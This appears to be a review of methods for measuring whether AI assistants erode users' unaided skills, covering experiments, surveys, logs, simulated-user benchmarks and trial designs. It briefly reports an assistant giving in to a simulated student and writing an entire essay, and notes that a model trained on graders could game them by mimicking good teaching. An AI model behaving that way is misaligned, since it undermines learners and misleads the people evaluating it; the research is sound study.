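The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass that check without knowing any arithmetic. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, leaving more weak participants in the AI group. If the excluded people would have solved 20% of the test problems, including them would shrink the gap from 17 percentage points to about 4.

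The second experiment fixed this with a short test before the assistant appeared. Exclusion rates were then similar, at about 12% and 13%. The control group also had a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, and lost it before the final test. The gap in solve rates fell to 6 points but was still statistically significant. The difference in skip rates was not significant (p = 0.24), so the evidence that AI makes people give up on fractions is weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores.

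In the third experiment, people answered five reading questions with or without the assistant and then three more without it. Both differences were significant this time.

The tests were very narrow. With three problems, only four scores were possible. In both fraction experiments, the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, also appeared in the practice set, so anyone who remembered working it out had an advantage. Two of the three reading questions were nearly identical. Both paired a text reporting short-term harm with one arguing that benefits take years, and both had the same correct response. These flaws matter less when comparing randomized groups than when judging one person, but the results cover much less than "independent performance" in general.

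### Lost skill, lower effort or annoyance

The control group probably improved by working through the practice problems, while many people in the AI group did not. Ten minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make adults forget how to multiply fractions, so the AI group probably missed a gain rather than lost a skill. That would still be a real difference in skill. But the AI group may also have tried less hard, or been annoyed that the assistant was gone.

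Skipping explains only part of the gap. Among the problems that people attempted, the AI group still solved a smaller share: about 71% against 83% in the first experiment, 79% against 83% in the second, and 83% against 90% in the third. Low effort could still explain some of the remaining gap, because people can also type a careless answer, and Liu and colleagues had told them that their pay didn't depend on accuracy.

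The second experiment's sidebar was meant to make the change equally jarring for both groups, but losing three worked examples is much less frustrating than losing an assistant that answers every question. People who said they used the assistant mainly for answers solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 89% for those who didn't use it. This pattern fits all three explanations. It also partly reflects who chose to use the assistant, since the people who didn't use it did better than the control group, who had no assistant.

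A later experiment with similar fraction problems found a smaller gap. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) told participants in advance that they would take the test alone, and wrote six new problems for it. People who had practiced with an ordinary assistant solved 62%, against 65% in the control group, not a significant difference. They also reported slightly more mental effort on the test than the control group, so there was no sign that they had stopped trying.

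Maier and colleagues analyzed each answer with a model much like the Rasch model, but with an added term for the person's group. They estimated that a control participant with a 50% chance of solving a problem would have had about a 44% chance after practicing with the assistant, but the data are consistent with anything from 30% to 60%. That range easily includes an effect as large as the one in Liu's second experiment. The assistants also differed between the studies. Maier's gave a full solution only on request, and 39% of people with the ordinary version asked for one at least once, whereas 61% of Liu's participants said they mainly wanted answers.

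The same test gave some support to a design change. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. For someone with a 50% chance of solving a test problem, the messages raised the estimated chance to about 60%. That estimate ranges from just under 50% to 70%, so even several hundred people were barely enough to detect the improvement.

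Researchers could better separate skill from effort by paying for correct answers on the test, which would give everyone a reason to try. They could also repeat the test the next day, when any annoyance should have faded but a difference in skill should remain.

### A model of hidden ability at work

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, did pay for correct answers. They analyzed 124 people who solved logic puzzles that required putting six objects in order according to five rules. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. In the middle period, some had no help. The rest could spend points to see the correct position of one object, and the number of points required was randomly set low or high to make some people use the help more than others.

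In the last period, the three groups were equally accurate, but people who had previously received cheap help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none. A test that counted only correct answers would not have shown this difference.

The researchers therefore inferred ability from both accuracy and speed. In slightly simplified notation, their model is:

**accuracy = average accuracy + θ + error**

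**log of time = average log of time − θ + error**

**θ after = θ before + δ**

θ is a person's ability, and people with higher θ are faster and more accurate. δ is how much the person's ability changed. The model estimates θ and δ together, along with the uncertainty in each. It lets δ depend on the person's starting ability and on how much of the middle period they spent reasoning without help.

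Ability rose by about 0.67 on average, on a scale where starting abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. Much of this gain came from practice. People who never used the help went from 2.0 to 3.9 correctly placed objects per minute in under an hour, so without a control group, researchers could have credited an assistant with nearly doubling people's skill.

One extra minute of reasoning alone, out of the 20 available, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. But people chose how long to think before asking for help, so this is not evidence that the extra thinking caused the gain. In the randomized comparison, the group with cheap help improved less than the group with none, but the difference was significant only by the lenient standard of a one-sided test at the 10% level.

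The model also has to treat slowness as a sign of lower ability. If people who had used easy-to-get help were just being more careful afterward, the model would wrongly count their care as a loss of skill. The average gain is clear, but the range of plausible values for any one person's δ is wide.

### Why change is harder to measure than level

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose that a test has a reliability of 0.85, which is good, and that people take one version before using an AI and another version afterward. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.75 and are equally spread out, then:

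**reliability of the change = (0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.40**

We can see why by setting the variance of each test's scores to 1, so that 0.15 of it is error. Subtracting one score from the other cancels most of what they share, leaving a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.50. The errors are independent, so they add up to 0.30 instead of canceling. That leaves 0.20 out of 0.50 for real differences in how much people changed.

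Change scores can be reliable when people really do change by very different amounts, according to *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, which gives the general formula. If the two tests correlated at only 0.50, the reliability would be 0.70. But an AI system that shifts most people's skill slightly would leave the correlation high and the reliability low.

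For one person, measurement error is usually larger than the effect. *Beyond Ease of Use*, a study of students learning to program with AI, uses a standard check called the reliable change index. By that check, a person's score in this example would have to change by about 1.07 standard deviations to rule out measurement error at the 95% level. The effects in the experiments above range from 0.2 to 0.74 standard deviations. If someone's skill really fell by 0.2 standard deviations, their score would still have a 36% chance of going up.

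Average change can be measured much more precisely because random errors in different people's scores mostly cancel. With 1,000 people using the AI and 1,000 in a control group, the difference in average change would have a margin of error of about 0.06, small enough to detect a loss of 0.2. The reliability figure can even be misleading when the goal is to measure an average. *Beyond classical metrics* points out that if everyone changes by the same amount, a change score can have a reliability of zero without the test being at fault. The reliability is zero because people don't differ in how much they changed, but the average change may still be clear.

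A company could therefore learn whether an assistant is making its users less skilled on average without being able to tell which users are affected. That may be enough for monitoring or for choosing between two designs, but not for rewarding an assistant based on each user's test result, since most of the variation in that reward would be noise.

However, averaging can't remove an error that everyone in a group shares, such as annoyance at losing the assistant. Noisy tests also make effect sizes look smaller, because noise increases the standard deviation that researchers divide by. *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep*, a meta-analysis, found this problem in studies that score memory as a change overnight. On a test with a reliability of 0.5, a true effect of 0.40 would appear as about 0.28. Effect sizes from a three-problem test and a 14-question quiz are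 therefore not directly comparable.

Noise can also make a tool appear to help weak users most. Some people score low on the first test through bad luck, and they tend to score higher on the second even if their ability hasn't changed. *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data* lists the resulting negative correlation between starting score and change among the standard objections to change scores. A control group guards against this mistake, because its low scorers should improve for the same reason.

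### Later tests and different problems

Liu, Maier and Shen and their colleagues all tested people straight after practice, but a later test can reverse the result. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had students read a passage and then either reread it or try to recall it. The students who reread it remembered more after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%).

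Skill also has to transfer to problems that people haven't practiced, and it may not transfer far. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes an extreme case. After more than 200 hours of practice, a student could repeat 79 random digits, up from seven, partly by treating them as running times. He could still repeat only about six letters. A digit test alone would have shown a huge improvement in memory, but he had learned a method for remembering digits. Maier's new fraction problems are a modest check on transfer, since they used new numbers but the same operations.

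The size of an effect therefore depends heavily on who wrote the test. Kulik and Fletcher's *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) reviewed 50 evaluations of tutoring software, all done before ChatGPT. The average effect was about 0.73 on tests that researchers or teachers wrote for the evaluation, but only 0.13 on standardized tests. Cheung and Slavin's *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education* (2016) covered 645 studies of school programs and found effects about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on other tests.

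The larger effects may still be real. A standardized mathematics test covers years of material, so it can easily miss progress on one chapter. But a test written alongside a tutor may share the tutor's wording and types of problem, as the Turkish exam's questions matched the practice questions. Using both kinds of test, along with some problems in between, would show how far the learning extends.

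### The same test ten years later

Long-term tracking is also difficult because what a test measures can change even when its questions stay the same. The best-known example is the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. In *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984), James Flynn estimated that Americans gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. By 1978 standards, the average American of 1932 would have had an IQ of about 86. Few people believe the average American was that slow in 1932, so the gain probably reflected something besides intelligence, such as more schooling or more practice with abstract puzzles.

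Comparing scores across years requires measurement invariance, which means people with the same ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whatever their year or group. In the Rasch model, each question's difficulty b has to stay the same. Wicherts and colleagues checked five sets of IQ data in *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?* (2004) and found that measurement invariance did not hold. Increases in the abilities the tests were meant to measure could not fully explain the rise in scores.

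The same check would work for skills affected by AI, up to a point. Suppose that after ten years of AI coding tools, programmers find it much harder to recall the name of a command but no harder to spot a security hole. Researchers would notice that the questions about names had become harder relative to the others. They would then have to decide whether recalling names is still part of programming skill. If it is, the lower scores show a real loss, and if it isn't, they should drop those questions from the comparison.

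But the Rasch formula contains only θ − b. If every question becomes half a unit harder, the answers look exactly as they would if everyone had lost half a unit of ability. This could easily happen to tests taken without AI. Most programmers today learned to work without an assistant, but in ten years many may never have tried. Taking the assistant away could then lower their scores on every question, partly because working without it is unfamiliar. Researchers could give people a day to get used to working without it before testing them. If scores recovered within that day, much of the apparent loss would have come from unfamiliarity.

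## Surveys, conversation logs and simulated users as substitutes for tests

A good unaided test needs supervision, fresh questions and people willing to take it, so a company with millions of users can test only a few of them. Surveys, conversation logs and simulated users are much cheaper. A survey records what people believe about their abilities, and a log records what they did while using the AI. In a simulation, one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant, which shows how the assistant behaves. None of the three measures unaided capability directly, so a developer who relies on them has to show that their results track what people can do alone.

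### How capable people feel

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) is an early attempt to find out whether AI is good for the people who use it. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) summarizes the results in detail in *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026). Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. Among those 624, the average self-rating of capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Their ratings of life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships didn't change significantly. Capability ratings fell by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24, three times the average drop.

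Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall. Ratings rose slightly among people whose use increased, according to Phoenix (凤凰网) in *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026). September is also when many young people start school or a new job. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude and didn't test participants' skills, so Anthropic doesn't claim that AI caused the fall.

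The fall may not reflect a loss of ability. The capability questions were about whether people could take on bigger challenges than a year ago, whether they kept gaining knowledge and skills, and how confident they were in their work. Someone who learned a great deal last year and leveled off this year would agree less with the first two statements without having lost any skill. Agreement fell most, by 0.12 points, on the statement about gaining knowledge and skills. Anthropic suggests that people may have felt they were improving more slowly.

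Anthropic sorted 1,221 descriptions of skill changes that 535 people gave in interviews. Of these people, 80% described improving or gaining at least one skill, and 15% felt that at least one had weakened. About 69% of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI, compared with 39% of the descriptions of improvements in existing skills. People also described the same skill differently. In 125 mentions of writing code line by line, people called it a new skill in 31%, said they had handed it to the AI in 32%, and said it was getting worse in 17%.

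People who had handed a skill to the AI, or felt one weakening, didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that they may be counting the AI's abilities as their own. If so, someone could rate their unaided skill in March and their skill with AI tools in September, and report an improvement even though their unaided skill had declined.

### When people change their standards

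Psychologists call this "response shift". It also happens when people keep the same idea of a skill but raise their standards. A new programmer might rate her skill a 4 in March, read a lot of expert code over the summer, and rate it a 3 in September even though she has improved.

One remedy is to ask people in September to rate themselves both as they are now and as they were in March, so that both ratings use the same standard. George Howard and colleagues proposed this in *Internal Invalidity in Pretest-Posttest Self-Report Evaluations* (1979). But people's memories adjust to what they expect. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who took a study skills course. Afterward, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had reported at the time, and they expected better grades, but their grades didn't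 improve.

Researchers can also ask everyone to rate the same fictional people. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), Gary King and colleagues tried this with questions about political influence. Respondents in China reported having more say in government than respondents in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the fictional people. An AI company could describe a few programmers and ask users to rate them in March and again in September. If the ratings fell, users' standards had probably risen.

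Another problem is that some people give high ratings to everything. In Anthropic's study, people who used AI more deliberately also rated themselves as more capable, with a correlation of 0.21. According to Huxiu, this relationship weakened when the researchers adjusted for this habit. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones reduces the problem if the habit is constant, because it raises both ratings.

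Random assignment cancels out any change in standards that both groups share. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. The same design would work less well for self-rated skill, because two weeks without AI might show people how much they had relied on it and so change the standards they rate themselves by. A short skill test at the end would avoid that problem.

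### Comparing average ratings

Even if nobody's standards change, the average rating can fall while average capability rises, because averaging counts the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Suppose everyone answers 4 in March, and in September 45% answer 5 and 55% answer 3. The average rating falls from 4 to 3.9. But if the step from 4 to 5 represents one and a half times as much capability as the step from 3 to 4, average capability has gone up.

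The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang make a stronger version of this objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). People who choose the same answer can differ in how happy they are, and the survey doesn't measure the difference. Bond and Lang show that ranking two groups by average happiness requires assumptions that the answers almost never justify. Under the usual assumption that happiness follows a bell curve, the ranking holds however the scale is stretched only if happiness is equally spread out in both groups. Otherwise, stretching one end of the scale can reverse the ranking. They reversed standard results in nine well-known areas of happiness research this way.

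Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik reply in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020) that many reversals require people to use the scale in an implausibly uneven way. Le-Yu Chen and colleagues respond to the same problem in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2022) by comparing medians. Stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle, so it can't reverse a ranking of medians. But the median reveals little about people at the extremes, so a tool could harm the weakest tenth of users without changing it.

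The objection is less serious for capability than for happiness, because researchers can test capability. If they test a few hundred survey respondents, they can see how much people who answer 3, 4 and 5 differ in unaided skill. They would have to repeat the check over time, since the relationship between answers and skill may change as people get used to AI. A survey could then help monitor a large population, but a fall of 0.09 on a scale that hasn't been checked against tests is weak evidence about skill.

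### What conversation logs leave out

Logs record what people do, so they avoid the problems of self-rating, and they cover far more people than any trial. But Fan argues that they mostly cover the wrong people for studying how skills develop. A person's "stock" is the skills they already have, and "formation" is acquiring new ones. The same person can use their stock in one domain while forming a new skill in another, as when an experienced programmer learns an unfamiliar library.

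AI companies have published analyses of millions of conversations, mostly from skilled people at work. Fan compared AI use with education requirements across 670 American occupations. Average exposure to AI was 12–13% in occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree and less than 1% in those that require little preparation. Neither this comparison nor the logs show which users were learning something new. Trials measure what people can later do alone, but most include no more than about a thousand people, often students. Fan calls this mismatch the stock-formation gap.

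As a result, the two kinds of evidence can seem to disagree when they are about different things. According to PPC Land, Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded in their conversations more often than newer users, after allowing for the type of task, the model and the country. This may be because people get better at using the tool, or because those who got poor results stopped using it. The finding doesn't show whether experienced users could do more or less without Claude.

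The mathematics platform in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* logged both practice and test results because assessment was part of the product. General-purpose chatbots have no comparable assessment, so their logs lack test results.

### Two pilots that failed

The words in a conversation might still reveal how much of the thinking the user did. Fan's first pilot study shows how easily such labels go wrong. The aim was to classify 2,644 descriptions of work tasks by the kind of thinking they require, using only the main verb in each. Two people then classified 100 of the descriptions by reading them in full. Researchers often measure agreement of this kind with Cohen's kappa:

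**kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.80 between the two people but only 0.49 between them and the verb method. People could apply the categories fairly consistently, so the weakness was in using verbs as a shortcut to assign them.

The second pilot used conversations and grades from 181 university students. The gap between their assignment and exam scores could have had causes other than AI, as discussed in the previous section. Fan also compared students who used the chatbot in different ways, but the groups were too small for the comparison to detect any plausible effect.

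These two problems make each other worse. Suppose that half the students delegate their thinking to the AI, that this lowers their scores on a later exam by 0.2 standard deviations, and that a classifier identifies both kinds of student correctly 80% of the time. Each labeled group then includes some misclassified students, so the apparent loss shrinks to 0.12 standard deviations. A simple study would need about 1,090 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, up from about 390 with perfect labels.

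Fan proposes a study that would provide the missing link between students' conversations with AI, shared with their consent, and the same students' scores on unaided tests. The tests would cover the topics they had discussed with the AI and include new kinds of problems and questions asked after a delay. Fan expects effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the study would need thousands of students. Companies already have some of the tools for this. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links people's survey answers to their Claude usage through a privacy-preserving system, and a similar system could in principle link test scores. Fan would keep the data from the teachers who grade the students, because otherwise the study could become a way of policing AI use.

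### OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI is developing something close to this. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, built with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, an education research group. It has five parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| System instructions | Change how the model teaches |
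| Learning interaction classifiers | Find moments of learning in de-identified conversations and label features such as engagement and error correction |
| Learning quality graders | Score whether the learner reached their objective and whether the exchange followed good teaching practice |
| Longitudinal learning graders | Track changes in the same learner's conversations, such as persistence and planning |
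| Standardized measures | Give learners established tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after access to ChatGPT |

The classifiers and graders work from conversations, so they can miss the behavior they are meant to detect. A student who closes ChatGPT and spends an hour solving a problem on paper is very persistent, but the log shows only that the conversation ended. The standardized measures test the learner directly, but they cover general abilities, so a student could fall well behind in algebra without any change in memory or creativity. Where schools provide exam scores, the suite can include them, and they would be a better check on what students learned in a particular subject.

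OpenAI plans to use the suite to improve its models as well as to study them. That makes errors in the graders more harmful, because a model could raise its scores by making conversations look more like good teaching. OpenAI also wants educators to decide how to weigh outcomes against each other, and doesn't expect a single measure to be right for everyone.

The suite grew out of a trial of study mode, a set of instructions that makes ChatGPT guide students through problems with questions and practice. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. The control group used online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated summaries turned off. The others used one of two versions of study mode for about 40 minutes before each exam. OpenAI compared everyone who was offered study mode with everyone in the control group, whether or not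 they used it for the full time. This comparison measures the effect of offering the tool, which is what a school would need to know.

In microeconomics, students who were offered study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. In neuroscience, their scores were somewhat higher, but OpenAI couldn't distinguish the difference from chance. Technical problems had reduced some students' study time. When two exams are each tested at the 5% level, there is a nearly 10% chance that at least one difference will look significant by luck, so the microeconomics result needs repeating. OpenAI described the results as early and was still analyzing the data.

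The trial also had no group that used ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether study mode's guidance helped more than plain answers would have, which is the comparison that matters most for product design. The published results don't include a delayed test either, although OpenAI stresses that lasting gains are what matter. Fan found no public evaluation of learning outcomes for any company's learning mode through mid-2026, but OpenAI had published these results in March.

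A much larger study was underway in Estonia when OpenAI announced the suite. It covers nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months, and OpenAI describes its wider validation of the suite as a randomized trial. With that many students, researchers could detect effects far smaller than the study mode trial could. They could also check whether students whose conversations get high scores from the graders do better on independent exams. Even a strong correlation wouldn't establish that good conversations help students learn, because better students may simply have better conversations.

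### When a company measures its own product

OpenAI makes the product, is designing the measure, and collects much of the data. It would benefit commercially if schools accepted the measure as a standard and ChatGPT scored well on it. A company in that position can choose outcomes that its product is likely to improve, or a comparison group that is easy to beat. It can also keep adjusting its graders until the scores look sensible, using mainly its own product to judge what is sensible. The reviews of educational research in the previous section found that effects tend to be much larger on tests written by the people running the study.

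Companies do publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic reported that its users felt less capable, and OpenAI reported the neuroscience exam as well as the microeconomics one. Company researchers also have data that nobody else has. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) points out that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real use. In the pilot it describes, three outside research groups designed their own studies and analyzed the data that Anthropic collected for them. This gives outsiders control over the questions, but they still depend on the company for access and accurate data.

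Tartu and Stanford's involvement is therefore reassuring only insofar as they control the important decisions. They should choose the main outcome before anyone sees the data, get exam scores directly from schools, and be free to publish a result that OpenAI dislikes. The exam scores are especially valuable because OpenAI neither writes nor marks the exams. OpenAI plans to release the suite publicly, which would let other researchers run it on competing products and look for flaws.

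### Simulated users

Developers can test an assistant before release if no real people are involved. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines 809 measures of behavior from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 check whether an assistant does something helpful, such as suggesting small steps for the user to try, and 349 check whether it avoids something harmful, such as doing a student's work for them.

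For each measure, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then played the user for up to six turns. It was told to pursue the user's goal and try to make the assistant fail, for instance by repeating a request or mentioning a deadline. GPT-5.6 Luna then read the conversation and judged whether the behavior was present. Testing ten assistants this way produced 48,540 conversations.

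On average, the assistants passed 68.7% of the checks for helpful behavior and 53.1% of the checks for avoiding harmful behavior. Learning and skill development had the lowest pass rates of all 14 areas, at 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student facing a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The assistant first asked for the student's ideas, but under pressure it supplied both and the entire essay. Since the simulated users were trying to cause failures, these rates don't show how often assistants behave this way in ordinary use.

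The automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so the kappa is 0.667. But the outside experts reviewed only 18 of the 809 measures. Several experts reviewed four of those, and they agreed least about whether an assistant had supported a user's learning step by step. Two experts gave the same verdict on that measure only 44% of the time, so the judge can't be very accurate on it.

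The judge was also one of the ten assistants being tested. It came second on both kinds of check, behind GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model. The two OpenAI models may really have behaved best, but language models sometimes favor their own writing, so it would be useful to compare the scores with those from another company's judge. On one benchmark, about assistants intruding on users' planning, all ten failed every check for avoiding harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to examine the scoring before treating that as a real weakness in the models.

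Other benchmarks take a similar approach on a smaller scale. HumanAgencyBench tests whether assistants support users' control over their own lives, for example by encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. The Flourishing AI Benchmark scores answers on seven dimensions of a good life. Each conversation has only one user message, so the benchmark would miss an assistant that starts by asking for a student's ideas and later writes the essay. In the Cognitive Atrophy Bench, described in Vector Institute's *When AI helps too much*, clinical experts and graduate students evaluate responses from counseling conversations.

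### From an assistant's conduct to its effects

All of these benchmarks score the assistant's conduct. The website for ImpactBench, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, describes it as measuring AI's impact on human well-being, and gives each model letter grades on an "AI Nutrition Label". But according to the paper, passing a check on support for agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous or learn more. Decades of research on people connect some of the ingredients on a food label to health, while much less research connects an assistant's conduct to its users' skills.

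Existing trials suggest that the connection is weak. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial withheld full solutions, which these benchmarks would reward, but its students did no better on the exam than those with a textbook. Fan also describes a semester-long trial in which 329 students received different kinds of feedback from an AI. Students who got direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only reflective questions, because beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions. Revising isn't the same as learning, but a benchmark that rewards reflective questions could favor feedback that beginners can't use.

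Fan's explanation is that the help a system is designed to give doesn't determine how much thinking the user does. One student may click through hints without reading them, while another checks a finished answer line by line. A simulated user can imitate either student, but its behavior comes from its instructions, and it has no skill that the conversation could improve or weaken. A simulation can therefore show that an assistant gives in when a student asks for the answer, but it can't show what the student loses as a result.

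To connect an assistant's behavior with its effects on people, researchers would need to randomly assign real people to different assistants and test them later without AI. If assistants with higher benchmark scores also produced larger gains, developers would have some reason to trust the scores. Comparing ten existing models would not be enough. Even if researchers measured each model's effect perfectly and found a correlation of 0.5 with the benchmark, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. The models also differ in many ways besides the behavior the benchmark measures, such as how often they make mistakes.

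A better experiment would change one behavior at a time in a single model. Fan proposes randomly assigning learners to versions that give answers, give hints, comment on the learner's attempt, or only evaluate it. Beginners and experienced learners would both take part, since they may need different kinds of help. Researchers could run ImpactBench on the same versions and check whether its learning scores rank them in the same order as delayed tests of the learners. If the versions ranked differently for beginners and experienced learners, the benchmark would need separate scores for each group.

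## Separating the AI system's effect from everything else

A developer with a perfect test of unaided skill would still have to work out why the scores changed. People's skills improve or decline for many reasons, including practice, a new job and forgetting. An AI system's causal effect is the difference between how people do after using it and how they would have done without it (the counterfactual).

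When people use an AI system every day, its measured effect depends on what we compare them with, and different comparisons can even give effects with opposite signs. We could compare a doctor who has used an AI tool for a year with one who has never had it, or with one who gets it for the first time today. We could also take the tool away before making the comparison.

### Four effects of one tool

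Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects for people who make a series of decisions with an algorithm's advice. Suppose that doctors who have never had a diagnostic tool are right 70% of the time. They are right 80% of the time when they first get it, and 82% of the time once they have used it for months. If the hospital then takes it away, they are right only 62% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how the effects fit together:

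| Effect | Comparison | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Long assisted, against never assisted | 82 − 70 = +12 |
| Immediate | Assisted for the first time, against never assisted | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | Long assisted, against assisted for the first time | 82 − 80 = +2 |
| Skilling | Long assisted and now without the tool, against never assisted | 62 − 70 = −8 |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The skilling effect is not part of that sum, so the hospital can't calculate it from the doctors' performance with the tool. In this example, the tool helps every day while lowering the doctors' unaided skill by 8 points.

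The hospital could also overestimate the tool's benefit. If it tested its experienced users with and without the tool, it would find a difference of 20 points (82 − 62), although introducing the tool had improved diagnosis by only 12. The other 8 points are skill the doctors have lost.

Knowing a tool's immediate and habituation effects helps to improve it. If the tool does harm at first and helps later, people need training before they use it on real cases. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, people may be trusting it too much or have started to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing users to find out which.

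### Why randomizing case by case misleads

The easiest experiment is to flip a coin for each patient, so that every doctor works with the tool on some cases and without it on others. The comparison is fair only if seeing the tool's advice on one patient doesn't affect how the doctor treats the next one.

With the same invented rates, if using the tool on half of all cases produces half of the long-run changes, doctors would be right 81% of the time with the tool and 66% without it. The trial would report a benefit of 15 points instead of 12, because doctors have become less accurate on the control cases.

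The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi model doctors who agree with an algorithm more often as they get used to it. A long trial that assists half the cases then underestimates the benefit of full use, because its doctors never get as used to the algorithm as they would in a hospital that used it for every case. If the algorithm is right 80% of the time and long use raises agreement by 20 percentage points, the trial underestimates the benefit by 6 points. If doctors instead lose patience with the algorithm after seeing its mistakes, the trial overestimates the benefit.

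Wang and Baiocchi solve this by randomizing people instead of cases, in what they call a stepped double wedge design. One group has the tool throughout, one never gets it, one starts without it and receives it at staggered times, and one starts with it and loses it at staggered times. In week ten, for example, researchers can estimate the skilling effect by comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who have never had it, and the immediate effect by comparing people who have just received it with the never-assisted group. Both sides of each comparison are working in the same week, so a flu outbreak or a new hospital policy shouldn't favor either.

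The design needs a lot of people, because each comparison uses only some of the groups. In one set of simulations, when long use raised agreement with the algorithm by 20 points, the design estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization only with more than about 175 decision-makers. When long use raised agreement by 5 points, it needed about 3,700. If only the global effect matters, researchers running a small trial may therefore do better to randomize case by case and accept some bias. But they can't estimate the skilling effect from a case-by-case trial without strong assumptions about how people's behavior changes.

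Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, with a median of 89 decision-makers per trial. Only 51 examined how the effect changed with exposure or whether it lasted after the assistance ended, although in every trial at least some people used the algorithm more than once. These counts are approximate because Wang and Baiocchi used an AI tool to search for and sort the papers, then corrected many of its entries by hand.

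Even a well-run trial of this kind measures people's first decisions after the tool is removed. If they do worse, the cause could be lost skill, but it could also be surprise or lower effort, as in the experiments with fraction problems.

### The colonoscopy dispute

The most widely discussed estimate of how AI affects the skills of working professionals comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later.

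In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centers introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They were taking part in a randomized trial, so the system was on some days and off others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from about three months before the system arrived with AI-off examinations from the three months after. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The data are consistent with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had practiced for nearly 28 years on average.

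The study's main comparison is between patients seen before the AI system arrived and patients seen after, and patients were not assigned to those periods at random. Only the days with AI after the system arrived were chosen at random. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities".

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%. Within the later period, the system therefore seems to add about 3 points, but doctors using it still found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Neither difference is statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI had made the doctors worse on days without it, and that earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI for the same reason. If they are right, this is the case-by-case problem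 in a real hospital. But we would see much the same pattern if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. The study had no group of doctors who went without AI all winter, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

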